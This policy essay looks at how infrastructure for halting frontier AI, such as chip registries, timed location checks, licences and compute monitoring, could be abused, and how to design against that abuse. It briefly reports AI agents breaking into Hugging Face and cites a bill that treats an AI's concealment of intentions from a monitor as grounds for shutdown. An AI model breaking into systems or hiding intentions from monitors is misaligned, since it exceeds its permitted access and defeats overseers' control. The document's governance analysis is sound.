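# How systems built to halt frontier AI could be abused, and how to design against it

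## What halt infrastructure consists of and how each part could be abused

Halt infrastructure is the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping the training or use of frontier AI, set up before anyone orders a stop. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most proposals start with compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons: a large training run needs buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, export rules can keep chips from a buyer, and regulators can count the operations that chips perform. Data and algorithms can't be controlled in these ways because anyone can copy them.

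Some researchers want governments to build these means now, before they agree on whether to use them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the result an "Off Switch". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that sees a high likelihood of catastrophe on the present course, and they favour a worldwide halt. Their argument for preparation does not depend on these views, since people who disagree about a halt can still agree that humanity should be able to call one. The other argument for preparing now is lead time. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop controls inside chips, and that another four years would pass before enough chips carried them. A government that started in an emergency would have to act without these controls.

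The same machinery can stop a company that has done nothing dangerous. Every such system has a trigger, meaning the decision to halt and the authority to make it. In a wrongful stop, someone orders a halt when the danger for which lawmakers created the power is absent. In a failed stop, the danger is real, but somebody blocks or refuses the order, or it comes too late. Safeguards against one tend to make the other more likely. For example, each extra signature or hearing makes a wrongful stop harder, but it also delays a justified one and so makes it more likely to fail.

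### The parts

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sorts 35 technical interventions into six groups and gives each a preliminary readiness rating. "High" means there is no technological hurdle, "medium" means significant effort is needed, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

| Group | What it includes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
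| Chip location | Shipment records, location checks built into chips, registered data centres, inspections | Mostly high; low for built-in checks |
| Chip manufacturing | Spotting new factories, controlling equipment, inspecting or closing factories | High for spotting and closing factories; low for verifying control features in new chips |
| Compute monitoring | Thresholds, controls at data centres, controls inside chips or in software | High for compute thresholds and data-centre controls; low inside chips, in software and on consumer hardware |
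| Other monitoring | Capability reports, outside evaluations, auditors, whistleblowers, espionage | Mostly high; low for automated auditors |
| Limiting proliferation | Security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), restricted access, limits on open release | High for access limits; medium for security; low for models locked to particular hardware |
| Research | Tracking key personnel, banning lines of research, watching researchers' computers | High or medium |

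A separate list of emergency measures ranges from tracing a rogue system by its IP address to shutting down parts of the electricity grid. Barnett and colleagues doubt that even a partial grid shutdown would be enough to stop a system that had spread to personal computers.

Their taxonomy covers technology only. With law and diplomacy added, five parts matter most for abuse.

A chip registry gives each advanced chip an identifier and tracks it from factory to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Location verification checks where a chip is, for example by timing its replies to servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near. The chip signs the reply, making it an attestation, which is a signed statement about a chip's identity or state that an outsider can check. Barnett and colleagues rated built-in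 location tracking low in 2025. In spring 2026, Ansari thought that timing methods in software needed engineering effort but no fundamental research. A complete registry would show who owns computing power, how much they own, and where it is.

Compute monitoring collects information on how owners use their chips, from power draw to the details of the workload, which is the computing job the chips are running, such as training a model or serving its users. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already have the crudest of this information in their billing records. Ansari reports that classifiers using indicators such as power and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them on an operator who disguises the work. More detailed monitoring would count operations on the chip or use cryptography to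 prove claims about a training run. This would let a regulator establish more about a suspicious run, but it would also reveal more to a spy with access to the same data.

Off switches act on chips or on the services that run on them. The design with the widest reach is the operating licence, a signed permission that a chip needs to run and that someone must keep renewing. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1 per cent of its performance. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans a bill next year that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Simpler switches range from blocking one internet address to disconnecting a whole data centre. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that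 the party that controls the switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system.

A legal stop power obliges that party to act. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage. They also include a system's concealment of an "intention" from a monitor, which leaves far more to the judgment of whoever decides. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that a panel of experts advised California Governor Gavin Newsom in November to seek an emergency shutdown power for the state, for use when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system.

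An international body would hold some of these powers on behalf of many states. The proposals that Ansari surveys include an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips. Another proposal would require all or a majority of a set group of governments to approve operating licences. This licensing proposal goes well beyond the nuclear precedent, because the atomic agency works with the consent of member states and cannot disable a reactor remotely.

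### Four abuses and five abusers

A rival could use the system's data for industrial espionage, to learn a developer's trade secrets. If the developer's power draw and network traffic go to a monitoring agency, a rival who obtains three months of readings can estimate when a large training run began, how big it is and roughly when it will end, all without seeing any code. The rival can then time a product launch to spoil the developer's launch.

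Political control means using a stop, or the threat of one, to make a company serve the government's ends or to punish it for what it says. The closest recent case in the United States did not involve halt infrastructure. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found that this was likely unlawful retaliation against protected speech. If the Pentagon had also issued the licences for Anthropic's chips, it would have had a much quicker way to punish the company.

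Rules and features that look neutral can protect incumbents, the companies that already lead their market when a rule takes effect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, though it lists it as a benefit. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells cheaper chips for gaming, and some customers have wired these together to train AI in breach of its terms. Chips that report their own use would let Nvidia detect and stop this, but they would also close a cheap way into the market for newcomers.

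In selective suppression of rivals, the holder of the power halts one competitor and leaves similar systems running. The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's newest models raised this suspicion. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government reportedly planned nothing similar for comparable models. A state that issues chip licences can suppress a competitor in another country less visibly, by letting the licences for that competitor's chips lapse.

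The government that runs the system is the obvious potential abuser, because it has lawful access and doesn't need to break in. A foreign government may hold a seat on the international body, or attack from outside. Ansari thinks a state would struggle to tamper with thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing, which would spread through a whole production run. An insider, such as an inspector or an engineer at the chipmaker, can sell data or press a switch without authority. A rival company can lobby over thresholds, make the accusation that starts a stop, or bribe an insider.

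Someone who steals signing keys, unlike the others, can cause either kind of error. The thief can forge licences that keep chips running through a lawful halt or, where the design includes a shutdown command, send that command to someone else's chips. Built-in access points have failed before. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access, and in 1994 researchers found a flaw that gave unauthorised parties the same access, according to the security news site CyberScoop. The Clipper Chip exposed messages and could not halt anything, so it is evidence about the security of mandated access but offers little evidence about how often officials would misuse a switch.

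The table below lists the parts of halt infrastructure and how each could be abused. It also covers controls on research, because these apply to people as well as machines and tracking key scientists needs no new technology.

| Part | Power | Abuses it permits | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | See | Industrial espionage on capacity and sites; a target list for selective suppression | The running government, foreign governments, rival companies with a source inside |
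| Compute monitoring | See | Industrial espionage above all; political control through knowledge of what customers compute | Rival companies, foreign governments, insiders who sell data |
| Off switches and operating licences | Stop | Selective suppression; political control by threat of non-renewal; protection of incumbents where a chipmaker sets the terms | Whoever issues the licences, insiders, thieves of keys |
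| Legal stop powers | Stop | Political control; selective suppression; protection of incumbents through thresholds and compliance costs | The running government and the companies it favours |
| International body | See and stop | Industrial espionage through inspections; suppression of states without a vote; protection of whoever is ahead | Member governments with the votes, and their leading companies |
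| Controls on research | See and stop | Political control of scientists; industrial espionage | The running government, foreign governments, insiders |

### Seeing, stopping, and keeping the power ready

Ansari divides 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring and verification let whoever controls them see what a company is doing, and enforcement lets them stop it. A company may never find out that its monitoring data has leaked, but it would notice a wrongful stop immediately because its service would go down, and it could then challenge the stop in court.

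Monitoring tools are also closer to deployment than tools for halting AI. Ansari rates billing records, power metering and physical inspection as deployable now, but hardware off switches as still needing research. Cloud companies can already cut off a customer, but this doesn't work on developers with their own data centres. A government that builds the most feasible tools first will therefore face the espionage risk for years before hardware off switches give it much ability to halt anything.

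Monitoring can be used to shut down chips once it is connected to a system that controls them. Location data alone cannot disable a chip, but tying it to operating licences creates region locking, in which a chip shuts down wherever it cannot verify its position. This is a reason to put the monitoring feed and the licence keys under separate authorities from the start.

A standing halt system differs from a one-off order mainly in what the next official inherits. An official who issues a one-off order has to find a statute that roughly fits, defend that fit in court, and rely on a shutdown mechanism that someone else controls. These obstacles protect companies a little, but they come with no standards, which was Rozenshtein's complaint about the June order. A standing system removes the obstacles, because the mechanism, staff and legal authority are already in place when a new government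 takes office, whatever its motives. But it also lets lawmakers set the grounds for a halt, the required signatures and the appeal process before anyone knows who the target will be. A country that declines to build halt infrastructure can still abuse its power over AI companies by improvising, so whether a standing system would be safer depends on whether its limits hold when the person in charge wants to remove them.

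### What exists in December 2026

Export controls on advanced chips are in force, and EU law places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Some developers also have their own emergency procedures. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI designed an alarm system that requires staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

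Most of the rest has only been proposed. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Chip Security Act, which would make chips traceable without letting anyone disable them, had a clear path into the final US defence bill by 4 December but was not yet law. Foster's licensing bill, Lieu's federal shutdown power and the Californian shutdown power are also still proposals. The British government rejected a kill-switch amendment outright. In April, Ansari found only concepts and early negotiation for the international body.

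### Who wants it, who wants it fenced, who wants none of it

Barnett and Scher want the capacity to halt frontier AI and acknowledge its risks. They score four scenarios on four dangers. Their preferred scenario, an off switch followed by a halt, gets "Low" for loss of control, misuse and war but "Mid" for bad lock-in, meaning harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. An American government race for AI dominance gets "High" on three of the four. These are the judgments of people who favour a halt, yet they show no improvement on lock-in over today's light-touch approach, which also gets "Mid". Barnett and colleagues add that governments which wait until dangerous AI is in use will need much more invasive measures. Supporters of Lieu's bill also make a commercial case. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network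 predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers.

Others would accept halt capacity only with strong safeguards. Rozenshtein reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite a poll in which half of US adults wanted a pause in development, but object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a halt, what it would cover, and when it would apply.

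Designers can choose from several protections. A k-of-n rule requires at least k of n key holders to approve an action, so one corrupt official cannot act alone. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Managed access rules let a site shield secrets during an inspection while still answering the inspectors' question. A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Ansari doubts that engineering alone is enough, because perfect privacy conflicts with perfect verification.

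Some critics think the danger rules out halt systems altogether. The argument in CyberScoop is that Congress would be telling every attacker that American AI agents ship with a built-in weakness. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. Others think such systems would be futile. The British government gave this reason, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, saying that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. The scholar Mueller holds that controlling AI compute would require total control of distributed computing, a view Ansari calls the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

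The security objection is serious for a switch inside every product, because one flaw exposes everybody, but it barely applies to a registry of shipments. The futility objection depends on how far developers can spread training across ordinary internet connections. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters that way, but Ansari considers it unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. If it can, a halt system would bind only the companies that stay in visible data centres.

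## Deciding what chips must reveal about their location

Anyone who orders a halt has to know where the chips are, so a designer must decide early how much chip owners disclose. If they disclose too little, a smuggled cluster can keep running unnoticed through a halt, but overly detailed records would help spies, or an official looking for a company to suppress. Delay-based location verification, the method at the centre of the American debate, discloses little by itself, and most of the danger comes from the records that governments and chipmakers build around it.

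### How a timed reply limits the distance

A trusted computer at a known place, the landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back. The server checks the signature, which proves which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server also times the exchange. The signal had to travel both ways, so:

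distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer has declared that a chip is in Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply after 8 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is within about 800 km. A smuggler could use a microwave or satellite link to send signals faster than fibre, so a strict verifier uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and gets a limit of about 1,200 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so even this limit rules out the chip being there. A second landmark in Bangkok would set its own limit, and the chip would have to be within both.

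Congestion, roundabout cables and the time a chip takes to sign its reply only ever make the chip seem farther away than it is, by about 100 km for each extra millisecond. A reply that takes 25 milliseconds could come from Kuala Lumpur over a slow connection or from Hainan over a fast one. A slow reply therefore does not prove smuggling, and a system that disabled chips after slow replies would wrongly stop some whenever a cable broke.

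A smuggled chip can seem nearer to a landmark than it is only if a computer close to the landmark signs in the chip's name, which requires extracting the chip's key, or if the smuggler corrupts the landmark itself. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supports mandatory tracking, concedes in *The Chip Security Act* that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. FAI adds that a smuggler equipping a large data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument that tracking would work against ordinary smugglers, but it is weaker for a government that finds one flaw affecting every chip of the same model.

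Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that attackers can fake GPS signals and that the signals often don't reach chips inside data centres. Engineers have already demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

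Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the method's precision at about 20 miles at best. A signal in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small disturbances matter. The method can't distinguish neighbouring data centres or give a street address, and it doesn't reveal the workload or who is renting the chip. The reply does show the server which chip sent it, that the chip was switched on and connected, and the internet address it came from, which may identify the chip's operator or the city. A designer who wants only a coarse location has to make the landmark's operator discard that address.

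### What the alternatives disclose

A regulator can also send auditors, accept a company's word, ask for a live video tour or collect continuous readings from the chips.

| Method | What it discloses | Who learns it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | Chip identity, connection, internet address and a distance limit | Whoever runs the landmark server | Good while the chip's key and the landmark are secure; blind to chips that are offline |
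| On-site audit | Exact address, number of chips, equipment and layout | The auditors and readers of their report | Good on the day of the visit; poor if the operator knows the date |
| Company certification | Whatever the company signs, such as a site and a count | The regulator | Depends on honesty and on the penalty for lying |
| Video tour | The inside of the site, as far as the camera shows it | The remote auditor | The operator can stage it or fake the images |
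| Continuous telemetry | Readings on the chips' health and performance, and often their location | The company running the service | Detailed, but weaker where chips do not sign their reports |

An audit reveals far more than a timed reply, although it sounds like the more traditional and modest request. An auditor walking through a data centre sees how the machines are cooled and connected, which a rival might pay to know. But apart from taking the company's word, an audit is the only one of these checks that suits a site with no outside connection. Audits work badly when they are predictable. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the American bill's "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

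In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, suggests combining the methods. Timed replies serve as the first check, and an anomaly triggers a video or on-site inspection. This spares most operators a visit, but it leaves a gap during shipping and storage, when chips are switched off and can't answer a ping.

Timed replies are also cheap. CSET found in September 2026 that pinging was the cheapest option, according to an Infobae report citing MIT Technology Review. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, expected the American bill to require ten more government employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. That figure covers the agency's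 staff, whichever method it chooses, but not companies' costs. A government therefore has little reason to prefer the more revealing methods on cost.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the largest location system in operation whose size is public, started as a maintenance tool. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as a way for customers to watch how their chips performed across several data centres. The software is free. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists three uses from Nvidia's description in May: mapping a customer's chips worldwide, monitoring their health and checking their integrity cryptographically.

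On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside the company has checked the figure. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start, what will happen to operators who refuse, or whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

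The risk of abuse depends more on where the data goes than on the number of chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a read-only program on the customer's servers collects readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program is open source, so customers can check what it sends, but not what happens to the readings afterwards. Nvidia supplies competing companies and will hold information about all of them in one place, so a thief or a corrupt employee would need to break into only one service.

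The evidence is also weaker for older chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from telemetry and communication delay. The tool supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, an auditor would have to put more trust in the server that sends the report, which the operator controls.

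### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on exported AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 and have since changed it several times. The version described here is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, offered to the House defence bill on 28 June 2026. His co-sponsor is Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat.

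The amendment would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism can be a periodic audit, a periodic company attestation, a ping through a trusted landmark server, or any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip. Here an attestation can be a company's signed statement as well as a chip's. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee reserved company attestations for companies with headquarters in the United States and their subsidiaries. The 2026 version adds any entity that the Secretary considers reliable, which helps foreign operators but lets the Secretary decide which of them can use this lighter option.

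Who would receive the data depends on which provision the Commerce Department uses. Its final rule may require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after reasonable time for checks and repairs, so the government would learn only about exceptions. But another provision lets the Secretary keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip, and compel anyone in the supply chain to provide the information. The amendment sets no date for deleting the record, though it directs the Secretary to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when developing later, enhanced mechanisms.

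Other clauses would make selective treatment easier. The Secretary may vary the mechanisms by region and by party, in light of security interests, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. The "destinations of concern" include countries under a US arms embargo and any other country that the Secretary adds. An official could use this discretion to spare low-risk buyers, or abuse it to burden one foreign cloud company while exempting its competitor, and justify the difference on the grounds listed in the law.

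The clause on kill switches is narrower than many supporters claim. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The amendment provides that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which limits where a chip will work. An official therefore could not claim that Congress had ordered a kill switch. But the clause does not prohibit an official from requiring one under some other power, and the amendment expressly preserves the department's other enforcement authority. A ban would state that the Secretary "may not require" these features.

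The amendment also excludes chips in the United States from the requirements. As a tool for halting AI development, the Act would help an American official find chips in Malaysia but would provide no new information about an American developer's domestic data centre.

By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package. Eastland reported the next day that negotiators had made only minimal changes and would probably release the text within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act is likely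 to become law, but designers should check the clauses above against the enacted wording.

### The case for the Act and the case against it

Supporters' first concern is smuggling. Export limits achieve little if a buyer in a permitted country can resell the chips, and the government can't visit every data centre. The Act allows several methods, including audits for offline sites, but the Commerce Department decides which ones a company must use. The CAIS Action Fund also argues that companies, rather than the government, would prove where their chips are. That fairly describes the failure reports, but it leaves out the government's power to compile its own record.

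The industry's main objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said that in private technical discussions Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Less than three weeks later the company announced its own tracking requirement, which makes Foster's account more credible and the industry's claim of infeasibility hard to defend. The announcement doesn't settle whether a determined state could defeat the checks.

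The more durable objection is about trust. A foreign buyer has to believe that the software only answers pings and that a later update won't make it do more. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that a badly calibrated law could erode the confidence on which American chip sales depend. It also found that the 2025 draft didn't specify what should happen if someone compromised the protected part of the chip or faked its signals. Chinese regulators have already summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

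Location checks are only partly comparable to the Clipper Chip, though critics often make the comparison. The Clipper Chip exposed messages, whereas a signed reply to a random number contains nothing about the owner's data. The program that sends the reply still gives attackers something to probe, as does any program that answers messages from outside.

Operators worry about delay and paperwork. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that he accepted the need for safeguards but feared "vilifying an entire region" in South-East Asia, where his honest customers already face new licensing rules. He would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. Once an export licence depends on an optional tool, a company in that position has to use it in practice.

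### Will location data be put to wider use?

Critics predict that a government that first asks where chips are will later ask what they compute. A fair test of this prediction is the dispute over "workload verification methods", which the 2025 bill listed among the techniques that the Commerce Department was to study for possible later use. Critics took the phrase as a plan to inspect customers' computing. Supporters could answer that a study imposes no requirements. CSIS also described the draft as deferring more invasive measures, such as telemetry and deliberate slowing of chips, until after a feasibility study and a review.

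The phrase is absent from the June 2026 amendment, so the objection seems to have had some effect. But workload checks could still return through a process that the amendment keeps. Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, the Secretary must assess possible enhancements. These include "any other method" that the Secretary considers appropriate against "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. The Secretary may then require them on exports. Workload checks could plausibly count as a way to detect unauthorised use. The department would have to consult the public and report to Congress, but Congress would not need to vote again.

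Officials also have a practical reason to want chips to reveal more than their location. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how Chinese companies can rent chips in overseas data centres instead of smuggling them. A rented chip stays at its declared location, so every ping succeeds. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules against this kind of remote access. To enforce those rules, officials will need to know who is using a chip and perhaps what for, which they can't learn from any timing measurement.

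Fleet Intelligence has already gone through one such expansion. In less than a year, and before Congress had passed a law requiring such checks, it went from a maintenance tool for customers to an anti-smuggling check that Nvidia requires of neoclouds outside the United States. The prediction is therefore right about incentives, but the technical risk differs between systems. A log of timed replies can reveal where a company is expanding, but officials can't later use it to learn what the chips were running. Telemetry software is easier to extend because it already runs on the server and reports to an outside service. A designer who fears wider use should keep the location check separate from any program that measures performance.

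### Rules for a location check

Chips should reveal only their coarse location. If the purpose is to keep chips out of a country, the regulator needs to know only that a chip is inside a permitted region. In an emergency stop, inspectors need an exact address, because they can't act on a circle with an 800 km radius. The operator can lodge that address in advance with a separate custodian, who releases it only on a valid stop order. This adds a step during an emergency, so the custodian must be on duty at all hours and someone must rehearse the release.

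The companies that operate the chips should hold the detailed location data, and chipmakers should not collect their customers' logs in one database. Take an operator with 10,000 exported chips in Malaysia. An independent landmark service would time each chip's reply, return a signed "confirmed" or "not confirmed" to the operator and discard the chip's internet address. The operator would keep the log and send the regulator a daily cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later alteration. If 40 chips could not be confirmed for a week, the operator would report only those 40, and the regulator would never receive the other 9,960 replies. The regulator could ask for an explanation and then send inspectors without notice. Inspectors would also have to check a random sample of chips against the export records, because a dishonest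 operator could leave chips out of the log from the start.

The law should state the purpose of collecting location data and forbid other uses. "Detecting illegal diversion" is a good start, but it constrains little if one official can expand the list of forbidden destinations. Adding a purpose or a new kind of data should require a vote of the legislature. If lawmakers also want to use location data for halting frontier AI, they should say so in the statute and set the conditions there, since an anti-smuggling law contains no test for when a halt is justified.

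Every record needs a deletion date. Individual replies could expire after 90 days, except for those from chips under investigation. Smuggling cases can take years to build, so investigators can keep failure reports and audit findings for longer without keeping the movements of every honest customer. Deleting old replies would barely weaken a halt, which depends on where chips are now. Deletion can't remove copies that a thief or an intelligence agency has already made, so the landmark service should never store replies it doesn't need.

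## Deciding what monitors may learn about the computing itself

A location check shows where chips are, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. How much more a monitor needs to know depends on what the halt order forbids. If the order shuts a whole site, an electricity meter can confirm that the site has shut down. If it forbids only training, or only training above a certain size, the monitor has to tell one workload from another. A narrow halt does less economic damage but needs more intrusive monitoring, so the scope lawmakers choose also determines how much a monitor will see.

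### What a monitor could collect

The table ranks technical information from least to most valuable to a competitor. Customers' identities come last because the danger depends on which other information in the table they are combined with.

| Information | What a halt rule needs it for | What a competitor could learn | What a police agency could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Confirming a shutdown; finding large undeclared sites | When a big training run starts and ends, and its rough size | That a site is busy |
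| Chip-hours | Setting an upper limit on the size of a run | Computing budget and spare capacity | Which accounts are large, if the bills carry names |
| Cluster layout | Judging whether enough chips are connected to train a frontier model | How engineers divide a model among chips | Little beyond sites and suppliers |
| Network traffic | Checking whether results leave a site, or whether several sites train together | Number of users and signs of a coming launch | Who uses a service and when; what they write, if the contents are readable |
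| Workload type | Stopping training while services keep running | The balance between research and serving customers | Which customers train their own models |
| Code and data | Enforcing bans on particular methods or data | Training methods and datasets | Private documents and unpublished research |
| Model weights | Testing for dangerous abilities; confirming that a banned model is no longer running | The product itself | Traces of the training data; a copy to run in secret |
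| Cloud customers' identities | Adding up one customer's use across providers; knowing whom to order to stop | Client lists and fast-growing start-ups | Who computes what, and with whose money |

A police agency would rank these kinds of information differently. Model weights reveal little about any one person, while a record of who ran a workload can show what a journalist or a political party is working on.

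The least intrusive readings, such as power use, are also the easiest to misread. Like AI training, climate simulations and financial models draw a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes them for AI training. A regulator could use a power reading as a reason to ask questions, but it would be weak grounds for ordering a stop.

### Checking a compute cap with as little as possible

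Several proposed treaties would cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. Those four would impose outright bans above thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 operations.

Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations. A company opens a new cluster of 20,000 chips and runs it for a 90-day quarter. Each chip can do at most 10^15 operations per second, so one chip would need 10^11 seconds, or about 27.8 million hours, to reach the cap. Any run that uses fewer than 27.8 million chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours) must be under the cap, whatever its code looks like. The regulator has to assume each chip's top speed in its fastest number format, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers.

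Over the quarter, the cluster supplies 20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million chip-hours. That exceeds 27.8 million, so the total alone doesn't show whether the company complied. To confirm that it did, the regulator needs to know only that at least 15.4 million of those hours went to something other than one big training run.

The company could set aside 7,200 chips for serving customers, keep them off the fast network that training needs, and let the monitor watch only those. The other 12,800 chips don't need monitoring because they can't reach the cap within the quarter, even if they train a single model day and night. The regulator would need an inspector's count of the chips and evidence that the 7,200 were serving customers.

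This arrangement works for one quarter. If the company keeps training the same model afterwards, the check has to use a running total of chip-hours that includes any training done elsewhere. The regulator still only needs to know that the total is below the cap.

Richer sources would leak much more. An exact operation count would help a competitor estimate the model's size and the amount of training data. Daily readings would show any long pauses, which suggest failed experiments. The layout would show how engineers divided the model, while the code and data would reveal the method. None of this makes the answer more useful to a regulator whose only rule is the cap. Exact figures aren't always more reliable either. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence when the operator is dishonest, because they were built for debugging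 and are accessible through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software.

The cap creates pressure for more monitoring. A developer can stay below it by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, by improving an existing model, or by using more computing for each answer once the model is in use. A regulator would have to look at training data to catch a developer training on another model's outputs. Lawmakers should decide in advance which loopholes they will tolerate, because closing each one gives regulators a plausible reason to collect more information.

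### The names of cloud customers

The calculation fails if the company can rent extra chips elsewhere under another name. Regulators therefore want cloud companies to identify large customers, much as banks identify account holders. Ansari describes checks on a customer's identity, real owners, key staff and stated purpose for the computing. A US executive order of October 2023 required identity checks on foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

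Such a register would be useful to a police agency even if AI development were never halted. If a newspaper rented chips to search leaked documents, the register would show its name and purpose.

A high threshold keeps most customers out of the register. Ansari reports one proposal in which cloud companies would count chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal limit, without looking at anyone's data or code. Under the 10^26 cap, a first warning at 10 per cent would come at about 2.8 million chip-hours. A university group that rents 64 chips for a month uses about 46,000, so its cloud company would not need to report it.

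A large customer can still divide its work among several providers. To total a customer's usage without revealing its name, the providers could share a secret key and use it to turn each customer's company registration number into a code. The regulator would see chip-hours per code, and would need a court order to get the name behind a code that had passed the threshold. The regulator must not hold the key, because anyone with it can convert a list of all registered companies into codes and look for matches.

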